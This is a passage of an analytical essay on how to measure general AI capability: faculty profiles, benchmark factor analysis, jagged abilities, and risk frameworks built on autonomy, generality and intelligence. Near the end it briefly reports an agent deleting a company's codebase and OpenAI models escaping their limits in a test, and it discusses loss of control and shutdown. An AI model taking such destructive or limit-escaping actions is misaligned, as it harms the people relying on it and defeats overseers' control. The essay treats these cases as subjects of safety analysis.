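| Memory | Keeping track of facts, events, skills and intentions; forgetting what is out of date |
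| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, analogy, arithmetic |
| Metacognition | Knowing one's limits, judging one's confidence, noticing errors |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting habits, switching between tasks, working memory |
| Problem solving | Mathematics, algorithms, everyday physics, scientific discovery |
| Social cognition | Understanding other people's beliefs and feelings, cooperation, negotiation |

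The AGI Score of 2025 also has ten categories, but none specifically for attention, metacognition or social cognition. Speed makes up a tenth of the total score, while the Google DeepMind framework treats speed as a separate measurement because it depends partly on hardware. The framework includes control of a body or robot, although the 2023 principles did not require physical tasks.

A system might improve its profile by becoming better at deception, because social cognition includes both persuasion and deception. The paper notes that both could be harmful, so a better score isn't always desirable. The profile does not measure a system's tendencies, such as how willing it is to take risks.

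### The protocol and its three sample profiles

Evaluators would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities and vary in format and in how hard people find them. They should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators would calculate the percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty.

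The January index compares a model without tools to people without tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* instead recommends testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because customers use the parts together and developers often don't disclose how each part works. This makes some results hard to interpret, because a search tool can hide a poor memory, as it could on the AGI Score.

The paper describes three hypothetical profiles:

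- **Below the median in at least one faculty.** The system has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks.
- **Above the median in all ten.** The system will probably do well in many real settings.
- **At the 99th percentile in all ten.** The system can match almost anyone in the sample. The caption to the paper's chart instead describes this system as beating the best human score in every faculty, which a footnote calls a somewhat stronger test.

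The paper says that the second system matches the capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half can differ from one faculty to another. If the system is only just above each median, it outperforms only the people who are below the median in all ten faculties at everything. Assuming normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, that would be one person in eleven. Likewise, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten, so this profile is a much more demanding standard than being an average person. The claim about the third system is safer, because at most 10% of people could be above the 99th percentile in one or more of the ten faculties.

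This approach doesn't let a strength in one faculty hide a weakness in another, but it can let that happen within a faculty. The simplest way to score a faculty is to combine the results of all its tasks, so high results can offset low ones, as they could in the AGI Score. If memory consisted of two equally weighted abilities, a system three standard deviations above average at recalling facts and two below at remembering events would still score above average on memory. The learning tests might expose the weakness, but only if they checked whether the system retained what it had learned.

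The paper acknowledges other gaps. It finds too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and says that many good tests in other areas are public, so models may have trained on them. The list of faculties has no obvious place for abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. The paper also says researchers still need to establish how weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

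### Tests and results since March

Alongside its framework, Google DeepMind announced a $200,000 competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. The company asked entrants for tests of executive functions and of the four areas where the paper found the largest gaps.

zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, one of the winners in the executive functions track. In its farm games, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. One Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. Its output described this as a critical mistake, but the model then chose to finish the farm anyway. In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. A small Qwen model found a winning match-up on its third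 turn but kept testing worse ones until the rules changed.

These failures look like poor planning and poor flexibility, which the test was meant to find. But the human comparison group was only five people, who found the games trivial, while the protocol calls for a large representative sample. zxsimon also doubts that scores on the games predict performance on real tasks, and says the test hasn't shown stable results across different prompts and contexts.

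In November's *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues also measured a different kind of floor, whether models can solve easy problems every time and not just once. Given several tries, the best five models could solve every group of related questions. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and slightly different versions of the questions, their average score fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the difference between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A jaggedness index based on average scores would miss this unreliability.

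The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on randomly selected easy questions, because its designers built it from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. In *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Kelly (2026) announced another competition, on reliability, to accompany the exam.

Google DeepMind has apparently not published a ten-faculty profile of any real system. The gap is awkward because the company was already saying in September that AGI was close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

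Other researchers have profiled real systems with different methods. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* has a language model rate how much of each ability every question in existing benchmarks demands, then uses those benchmarks to estimate each system's abilities. The researchers designed the rating scale so that most adults would meet the lowest demand and only a small minority the highest. These proportions were a rough guide and were not measured in people, so the results can't replace the percentiles that Google DeepMind wants.

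*CogGym* (2026) does use human data, from a large set of psychology experiments, but it measures how closely models' answers resemble people's. On the experiments with enough responses for a reliable comparison, even the best model agreed with people much less than different groups of people agreed with each other. A model could score lower on *CogGym* because it correctly answered questions that people tend to get wrong. Morris and colleagues similarly warn that human-level AI need not be human-like.

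### A different group of people

The 2023 and 2026 percentiles are not comparable because they refer to different groups of people. The 2023 levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes comparing it with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). The AGI Score uses a third standard, a well-educated adult.

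The change matters little for abilities that nearly everyone has, such as recognising objects, but a great deal for rare skills. Suppose 1,000 adults take a programming test and 100 of them can program. A system beats 30 of the programmers and all 900 of the others. The 2023 comparison counts only the programmers, so the system is at the 30th percentile, too low for Competent. The 2026 comparison counts all 1,000 adults, so the system beats 930 of them and is at the 93rd percentile, high enough for Expert if the old cut-offs still applied.

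More generally, if a share $s$ of the sample has the skill, and the system beats a share $q$ of those people and everyone else, then the share of the whole sample it beats is

$$1 - s(1-q)$$

If one adult in ten can program, the 99th percentile of all adults is only the 90th percentile of programmers. If only one in a hundred can program, a system reaches the 99th percentile of all adults by outperforming everyone who can't.

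The broader sample makes sense for a test of general faculties, since there is no distinct group of people skilled at attention or memory. But memory also includes specialist knowledge of law, medicine and coding, and problem solving includes algorithms, so using the broader sample could raise a system's score in both.

The new comparison is easier in this respect, but the requirement to beat the median in all ten faculties is stricter than the 2023 rule of reaching a level on most tasks. A system could therefore gain or lose from the change, depending on its profile. If the programming system were exactly average at everything else, programming would be its only weakness on the 2023 comparison and its greatest strength on the 2026 one.

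## Whether breadth and depth come apart in today's models

A profile of ten scores adds little to a single score if all ten rise and fall together, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel conceded when they argued against the ladder. Language models' scores largely do move together, since a model that beats another on one test usually beats it on most of the others. This is good evidence for ranking language models on a single scale, but it doesn't show how uneven each model's abilities are.

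### How factor analysis works

Test results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. If the models that do well on one test also do well on the others, one number per model can summarize most of its row. Researchers use factor analysis, or the closely related principal component analysis, to find the number that does this best. They usually start by rescaling the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then find the weighted sum of these scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible, and report the share of the variance it explains.

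If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$, the share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Even $K$ unrelated tests produce a factor that explains $1/K$ of the variance, which is 20% for five tests but only 2.5% for forty. A factor that explains 64% of the variance on four tests and one that explains 50% on forty both imply an average correlation between tests of about one half.

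High correlations between tests also make the dispute over weights matter much less. Suppose ten tests all correlate at 0.7, and one index is built from the first five and another from the last five. The two indexes share no tests, yet they correlate at 0.92. If the tests correlated at only 0.2, the indexes would correlate at 0.56, and the choice of tests would matter a great deal.

### One main factor among language models

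The first results were mixed. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed only 29 models and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a strong general factor. That factor alone did not fit their data well, so they added a weaker one for knowledge and for reading and writing.

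Later studies mostly agree on one dominant factor. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component explained 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish. Two studies from 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used general benchmarks:

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the main factor |
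|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this pattern to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. Each benchmark gets a curve showing the expected score for a model at any point on the index. Epoch AI fits the numbers and curves together, so the data determine how hard each benchmark is and how much it counts. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

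Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes the data behind the index and finds that the first component explains about half of the variance. That is less than in the other studies, but with so many benchmarks it still implies substantial correlations. Epoch AI separately reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is only slightly lower for pairs in different categories (0.68) than for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding (0.79).

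If scores were normally distributed, the order of two models picked at random would reverse between two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 nearly a quarter of the time. Most of those reversals would involve models with similar scores, so the index is more reliable for large differences than for small ones.

These studies also cover only language models, which developers build to do many things. The chess computer Deep Blue could not have taken any of the tests. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field, so the index works best for systems that are already fairly general.

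### Why the factor is so strong

Release dates affect AI models' test results much as age affects people's. If five-year-olds and graduates took the same tests, one factor would explain most of the differences in their scores, and that factor would mostly be age. Epoch AI cites a test with results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

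Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight-line trend to each benchmark over time and analysing how far each model fell above or below it. The main factor's share dropped from 90% to 77%, still far above the 20% that five unrelated tests would give. Progress over time therefore explains part of the factor, but among models released around the same time, those that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the others.

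Model size is another possible explanation for Ilić and Gignac's general factor. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the number of parameters accounted for 25% of the variance in that factor, so other differences between models must matter too.

In people, *g* typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance. The higher figures for language models do not mean the models are more general than people, because the share depends on how widely the test-takers vary and may also depend on how alike the tests are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its result partly as a criticism of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

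The factor may also be weakening. When Krakauer analysed models from each release period separately on four tests, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for the next six months, then to 64% after the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. But the last figure comes from just four models, and when he pooled all the models released up to each date, the share stayed above 90%.

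### What remains after the main factor

Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component in its data, which was only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at long tasks on a computer, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics than their overall level suggests. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was among the five lowest, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

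Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the main factor. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are independent and each takes separate work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect.

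If skills improve together because they share an underlying ability, a skill that developers stop working on would keep improving with the rest. If they improve together only because developers work on all of them, that skill would stall, and the correlations that justify the index would weaken.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that the specialisation has partly lasted. Claude models still do better on software engineering than their general index predicts, but in mathematics Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 come within one point of their general index, a small gap given that 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

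After removing the main factor, Krakauer found that scores on competition mathematics correlated with scores on graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing code (0.53). The average remaining correlation across all pairs was −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation hidden under the general factor. But removing a factor to which five tests contribute almost equally forces the average to about −0.25, whatever the tests measure. The two positive pairs are therefore better evidence of specialisation than the negative average, though they rest on only 19 models.

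### A weakness that every model shares

A strong common factor is compatible with very uneven models. Here are three invented models and one invented person, with scores out of 100:

| | Mathematics | Reading images | Remembering last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Middle model | 60 | 20 | 4 |
| Late model | 90 | 30 | 6 |
| Person | 40 | 95 | 90 |

Across the three models, every pair of tests has a correlation of 1, so one factor explains all of the variance. Yet the models became more uneven. The gap between best and worst scores grew from 28 points in the early model to 84 in the late model, which is excellent at mathematics but scores very low on memory.

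Factor analysis misses this because it compares models only with one another. Rescaling each test's scores to an average of 0 hides how bad all three models are at remembering. If they had all scored zero, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did for long-term storage on the AGI Score, the scores would have had no variance and the test would have dropped out of the analysis. Tests on which every model gets full marks drop out for the same reason.

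Adding the person to the table changes the correlation between mathematics and reading images from 1 to −0.17. A single scale could rank the models perfectly even if people had no sensible place on it. This is why the jaggedness index measures each score against people's results.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same limitation. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains versions of the index for single subjects, which can show that a model is better at mathematics than its general level suggests. But Epoch AI scales every subject to match the general index, so these versions can't show whether models as a group are improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

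### Rating the questions instead of ranking the models

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measure each model without reference to the others. They repeat co-author Hernández-Orallo's 2021 objection that the results of factor analysis depend on which systems are included, and note that the results changed from three factors to one general factor within months in 2023.

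The first step is to rate each question on 18 kinds of demand, from 0 to 5 or more, using written guidelines. Eleven of the demands are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the guidelines to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

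A model's ability on each scale is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times would lower that score to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3.

The resulting profiles of 15 models only partly fit a single ranking. The oldest models, Babbage and Davinci, score low on almost everything, and OpenAI's o1 scores at or near the top. The models in between are harder to rank because their strengths differ. Knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while training to reason step by step improves logic, mathematics and the ability to pick out relevant information, even in small models. A small reasoning model can therefore score higher than a larger model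 on logic but lower on knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. For each model, they trained a simple predictor on the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. Each score below is the chance that the predictor rates a question the model got right higher than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, as would using the model's average score as the prediction, which is the same for every question.

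| Basis of prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A numerical summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings perform only as well as the trained language model on familiar tasks, but better on new ones. This helps in deciding whether to trust a model with a job it has not done before.

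This result is weaker evidence that describing models requires several axes. Questions that make high demands of one kind often make high demands of others, so a single rating of overall difficulty might have predicted success nearly as well, but the table doesn't include one. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales worked about as well as the full set. The crossing profiles are better evidence, since no single scale could produce them.

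The method also needs harder questions. On new benchmarks, the score for o1 fell to 0.71, partly because the collection had too few questions that o1 was likely to fail. The models of 2026 would be even harder to measure on the current scales, which Zhou and colleagues propose extending to level 10.

### Easy questions and repeated tries

A ranking by average score can also hide how dependable models are. *Humanity's First Exam* groups its 544 questions into families of four, each built from one simple question that people would be surprised to see a model get wrong. One such question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

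Kelly and colleagues compare 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each could solve at least 98.5% of the families when given several tries, so they look almost identical by that measure. When they had to be right every time, their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

Random errors could explain part of the drop for the best five models, from about 97% on a single try to 86%, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop could therefore come from occasional slips across all subjects rather than a missing ability. The concentration of errors in visual perception is better evidence of an uneven profile, especially because extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

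In Hernández-Orallo's sense, missing easy questions while solving hard ones is a failure of generality. On easy questions, the curve for the models in the exam is close to the ideal step when they are scored on a single try, but further from it when they must succeed on every try.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers an account of how models can improve at everything and stay uneven. He compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. The model is reliable near a pylon and less so in the middle of a long span. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span they are on, averaged over the distance walked, is 6.8 metres. Users likewise meet a model's weak spots more often than a count of them would imply.

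Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Every part of the bridge is now safer, which would show up in test scores as a strong common factor, but 80% of the distance people cross is still on the long spans. The difference between the spans has halved while their ratio is the same, so whether the bridge has become less uneven depends on the measure. The model is theoretical, and developers who knew where the long spans were could put new pylons there first.

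### Should tests measure generality instead of intelligence?

Dhar and colleagues argue that researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. They distinguish three assumptions behind current tests. *Generality* is the assumption that a system should do well across many tasks, *stability* that a fixed set of tasks can represent those tasks, and *realism* that success comes from a real inner capacity called intelligence. They think only generality is needed.

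They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot for all three sports. Another trains only for handball and badminton, and that robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence", but the three sports have conflicting requirements and share no such ability. The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without the other two assumptions, but its outcome depends on assuming that the sports' requirements conflict. If training for one sport helped with the others, the third engineer might do best.

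Their case against realism is sound. A strong common factor does not prove that a single capacity exists, because correlated scores can also come from overlapping demands and from developers who work on everything at once, as in Epoch AI's contingent world. Their evidence against intelligence tests is less convincing. They point out that models rank differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles than on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, but some disagreement is normal even between tests that correlate well.

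Dropping stability is harder than they suggest. They define generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks, which requires weighting the tasks, just as universal intelligence does. They propose that testers draw a fresh, representative sample each time, but someone must still decide what the sample should represent. Their best argument is that an average hides where a system fails, but that is a reason to publish a curve or a profile, and it applies equally to tests of intelligence.

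They also offer a mathematical argument for testing on many tasks. With $n$ tasks and $m$ questions in each, they say, the error in a model's estimated average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nm}$, which would make extra questions as valuable as extra tasks. But this formula leaves out the variation in a model's performance between tasks, which adds an error that shrinks only with $n$. A test therefore needs more kinds of task when a model's performance is more uneven. Suppose a model answers every question correctly in half of all tasks and none in the other half, so that its true average is 50%. If testers pick four tasks at random, one time in eight they will get four of the same kind and record 0% or 100%, even with a million questions per task.

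## Generality as one of three sources of risk

An uneven profile of abilities matters for safety as well as testing, because the harm a system can do may depend on what it lacks. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list dozens of features that affect safety, such as whether an operator can interrupt a system and whether it can modify itself. But they acknowledge that they do not fully consider performance, autonomy and generality. Two later schemes each explain danger with three measures, including generality.

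### Generality, capability and control

*Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) treats generality, capability and control as quantities that affect risk in different ways. Capability is the area under an agent's success curve and generality is the curve's steepness, as in Hernández-Orallo's 2021 metric. In the paper's example, a simple learning program has a capability of 3.32 and an average score of 0.28. Adding more and more problems that are too hard for the program would push its average towards zero but leave its capability unchanged.

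Control here means an agent's control over its own behaviour, not people's control over the agent. An agent with high control acts deliberately, so its path is easy to predict:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[H_{\max} - H(\mu, \pi)\right]$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is one environment.
- $H(\mu, \pi)$ is the entropy of the states the agent is expected to visit, which is higher when its path is harder to predict.
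- $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy possible.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over only those environments in which the agent fails with a probability of at most $\delta$, a small number that the tester chooses.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect risk to rise with capability, but not steadily. A very incapable system is dangerous because it fails at its job, though people can foresee that kind of failure. A more capable one may find solutions nobody anticipated. Once a system is better than people at a task, they can't fully predict what it will do, because if they could, they would be just as good at the task.

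Generality also has mixed effects. A system that can do more kinds of task takes longer to check, but one that is general across difficulty levels is reliable on all easy tasks. At the same capability, more generality of this kind means worse results on hard tasks, where mistakes may be more dangerous.

More control usually lowers risk, provided the agent's goals are safe, because the agent behaves more predictably. But Burden and Hernández-Orallo also use "control" to mean an agent's power over its surroundings, which can raise risk by leaving other agents less freedom.

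They illustrate the measures with a grid on which an agent moves one square at a time towards a goal. Some squares are pits, which the agent can never leave. The difficulty of a grid is the chance that an agent moving at random fails to reach the goal, and the risk is the chance of falling into a pit. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable. One that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid is a specialist.

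Burden and Hernández-Orallo describe these agents but report no results for them. They expect the random agent to have low capability, but the definitions give it 0.5 out of a possible 1. It succeeds with probability $1-h$ on a grid of difficulty $h$, so its curve is a straight line.

They also argue that more control must mean less risk on the grid, since an agent that rarely strays from a successful path has fewer chances to fall into a pit. This doesn't follow, because falling into a pit means missing the goal, so the risk is already at most $\delta$ in the environments that count towards control. Most of the danger may lie in the environments the measure leaves out.

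Suppose a bold agent takes one direct route to the goal on half of the grids and walks into a pit on the rest. A cautious agent reaches the goal by varied routes on the same half, and avoids the pits but doesn't find the goal on the rest. The bold agent has more control but a 50% risk, while the cautious agent has no risk.

### Broad services without a general agent

A group of systems can also be general even if no single system in it is. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that definitions of superintelligence confuse learning ability with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for knowing what to do. An expert given a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems.

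Chollet made a similar distinction in the same year to define intelligence, but Drexler uses his to look for safer designs. Developers can release an AI system as fixed software that performs its task without learning, which makes it easier to predict. The learning can happen in a separate development process that pools experience from many copies and tests each update before release.

Drexler then treats general intelligence as the ability to develop new skills, which a collection of AI services could provide by building new services on request. Separate systems could design a product, test it, criticise it and predict whether people would approve. Even AI research consists of tasks such as chip design and benchmark development, none of which requires competence at everything. The collection could therefore be broad and highly skilled without containing a general agent.

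He accepts that such services would bring risks of their own. They could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous general agent.

In the main reply, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agrees that AI services will become superhuman in many areas before any single system does. But he expects the services to converge into something like one agent with its own goals. If they do, Drexler's model might describe the early stage of AI well but not the dangerous stage that follows.

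*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, adds that he neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. His report left the impression that each task would get its own model, trained from scratch. A single language model now translates, writes code and answers legal questions, which means much of the breadth ended up in individual systems.

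The distinction between learning and competence has held up better, since GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are highly competent at many tasks but don't retain what they learn between sessions.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reads AGI as standing for autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, known in other schemes as performance. He argues that the most acute dangers come from systems that are high in all three.

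He first argues that generality makes a system harder to predict. A chess program may make unforeseen moves, but it will only play chess. With a general system, people can't be sure even what kinds of things it will do. An autonomous system acts with less human oversight, and a highly intelligent one could outthink the people trying to correct it. AI with all three properties could also replace people entirely instead of helping them with parts of their work.

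| Strong in | Examples |
|---|---|
| Autonomy only | A bot that bids in auctions |
| Generality only | GPT-4, a small language model |
| Intelligence only | AlphaGo, AlphaFold |
| Autonomy and generality | A trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability |
| Autonomy and intelligence | A self-driving car that drives as well as an expert |
| Generality and intelligence | A passive "oracle" that only answers questions; MuZero, which learned several games without being given the rules |
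| All three | People, and a future full AGI |

Aguirre expects even the pairs to need "major efforts to manage". He compares a tool to a chainsaw and a full AGI to a pet tiger. A chainsaw can kill someone, but it has no aims of its own. When he asks whether people could manage powerful AI tools, he answers "a clear...maybe".

### Aguirre's rules

Aguirre proposes five tiers of regulation. Several require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

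| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove |
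| 4 | Above a computing limit | Banned | Banned |

The computing limit would start at $10^{27}$ operations for training or $10^{20}$ operations per second in use, and countries could agree to raise it. Aguirre admits that computation is a very imperfect stand-in for capability, but regulators can measure it.

He also wants strict liability for systems that are high in all three properties, so that developers would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved them at fault. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that it used little computing power. Companies would therefore have a reason to leave out at least one property.

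The tiers also cover systems that fall short of Aguirre's full AGI, which would do nearly every cognitive task at least as well as top experts. To be strong in intelligence, a general system only has to match experts across "a broad range of tasks". A system with uneven abilities that forgets everything between sessions could therefore be in tier 3.

The tiers treat a system as either strong in a property or not, so a riskier system can fall in a lower tier. Suppose each property is scored from 0 to 1, a score of at least 0.75 counts as strong, and the risk of losing control of a system is the product of its three scores. A system that scores 0.7 on all three properties is then in tier 0 with a risk of 0.34, while one that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 is in tier 2 with a risk of only 0.08.

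Aguirre himself describes autonomy as a spectrum, and graded scores would reduce this problem. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, presents Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-step scale of generality as an alternative to the labels "narrow" and "general".

### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, reprints Aguirre's three-part diagram in its discussion of hazardous capabilities. The contributors, who include staff of AI companies and government institutes, agree that systems with all three traits are the hardest to align or control. They replace "intelligence" with "domain intelligence", meaning skill in a particular field.

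Their examples are similar to Aguirre's. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy, and AlphaFold has only domain intelligence. A future car that drove better than any human would have both, but they consider the risk of losing control of it negligible because it could only drive.

They then sort research by the property it limits:

- **Autonomy:** Sandboxing restricts what an agent can affect. The contributors mention an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025.
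- **Generality:** Machine unlearning suppresses a model's abilities in chosen areas, such as knowledge of biological hazards.
- **Intelligence:** Developers could match a system's ability to the job, since many people use chatbots for simple questions and summaries that don't need the most capable model.

Unlearning reduces a model's skill in one dangerous field but barely changes its generality. A chatbot that has unlearned virology can still do almost everything else. A few hundred steps of further training can also restore the missing ability, even in models designed to resist this. In one experiment, removing text about biological hazards before training made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning as methods applied afterwards.

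### Pairs that are dangerous without the third property

A passive system can cause great harm if a malicious user supplies the autonomy. In Aguirre's example, someone with enough money who wants a chemical weapon could try to hire a team of chemists, but would struggle to find people willing to do something so plainly wrong. A skilled and obedient AI would remove that obstacle. According to the Singapore contributors, several developers can no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone make biological weapons.

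Aguirre responds that people can govern such risks as they govern other dangerous technologies. He thinks better safeguards may be enough for models that companies keep under their control, but he wants strict limits on releasing powerful models that users can modify, because users can remove the safeguards. This is a reason to expect misuse to be easier to prevent, but a pandemic that a person starts with an AI's advice could still kill as many people as one that an AI starts alone.

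Skill and autonomy can also be dangerous without generality. The danger then depends more on which field a system works in than on how many fields it covers. A self-driving car has few ways to resist being switched off, because it can only drive. A program that could only find software flaws and copy itself through them would be just as narrow, but it might be very hard to stop.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo's point about incapable systems suggests that an agent with autonomy and breadth but little skill is more likely to cause accidents. The deleted codebase may be an example of such an accident.

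Even one of the three properties may be enough to make a system high-risk. In a note, Aguirre says that some especially risky uses should get more scrutiny. For example, he would probably put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. Such exceptions amount to dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of skill in one field at which a regulator requires extra safeguards.

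The case for requiring all three properties is strongest for loss of control. To keep acting against people's wishes, a system would usually have to work without their help, cope with many kinds of obstacles and outdo the people trying to stop it. Counting how many of the three properties are strong in a system is a much less reliable way to rank danger in general.

### Can a skilled general system stay passive?

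Google DeepMind's 2023 levels treat autonomy as a choice that people make when they deploy a system. People can indeed choose how much a system is allowed to do, but its ability to work alone depends heavily on skill. If a task has $n$ steps, every step has to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of completing the task is $p^n$. Aguirre uses a task of 20 steps:

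| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A model whose accuracy on single steps improves from 97% to 99.9% can suddenly complete, without help, nearly all tasks made up of such steps, even if nobody tried to make it more autonomous.

The definitions also overlap. Aguirre lists planning among the abilities that autonomy requires, while Google DeepMind classes it as a cognitive skill in its capability profile. The Singapore contributors show autonomy as a separate circle in the diagram, but in their glossary they define AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and add that this implies high autonomy.

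Aguirre concedes that pushing any of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He therefore counts a system as strongly autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" long tasks without much oversight. Under this test, a developer can claim that a system is passive only if it would stay passive after modest modification.

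Few leading models are likely to pass that test. The Singapore contributors report that users can now easily get agents that control a browser or a whole computer, and these agents run on the same kind of model as a chatbot. A system might also gain autonomy that nobody gave it. Burden and Hernández-Orallo warn that a capable and general system could exploit weaknesses in its surroundings to escape its limits, as OpenAI's models did in a 2026 test.

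Aguirre suggests several ways to keep skilled systems passive. Developers could train models with little ability to plan ahead, or oracles that avoid questions about what action to take. They could also follow Drexler and combine many limited parts, so that only the whole is both general and highly capable.

That last option makes it unclear what regulators should test, since every part might fall in a low tier even if the combined system could do the work of an AGI. Aguirre's computing limit avoids this problem by counting all the computation behind an output, including computation by other models. He hopes to keep the combined system under human control through mathematical proofs of properties such as a person's ability to shut it down. In 2025 such proofs were practical only for simple properties of quite short programs, though he expected AI to extend what could be proved.

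## Rules that turn on generality and rules that turn on one skill

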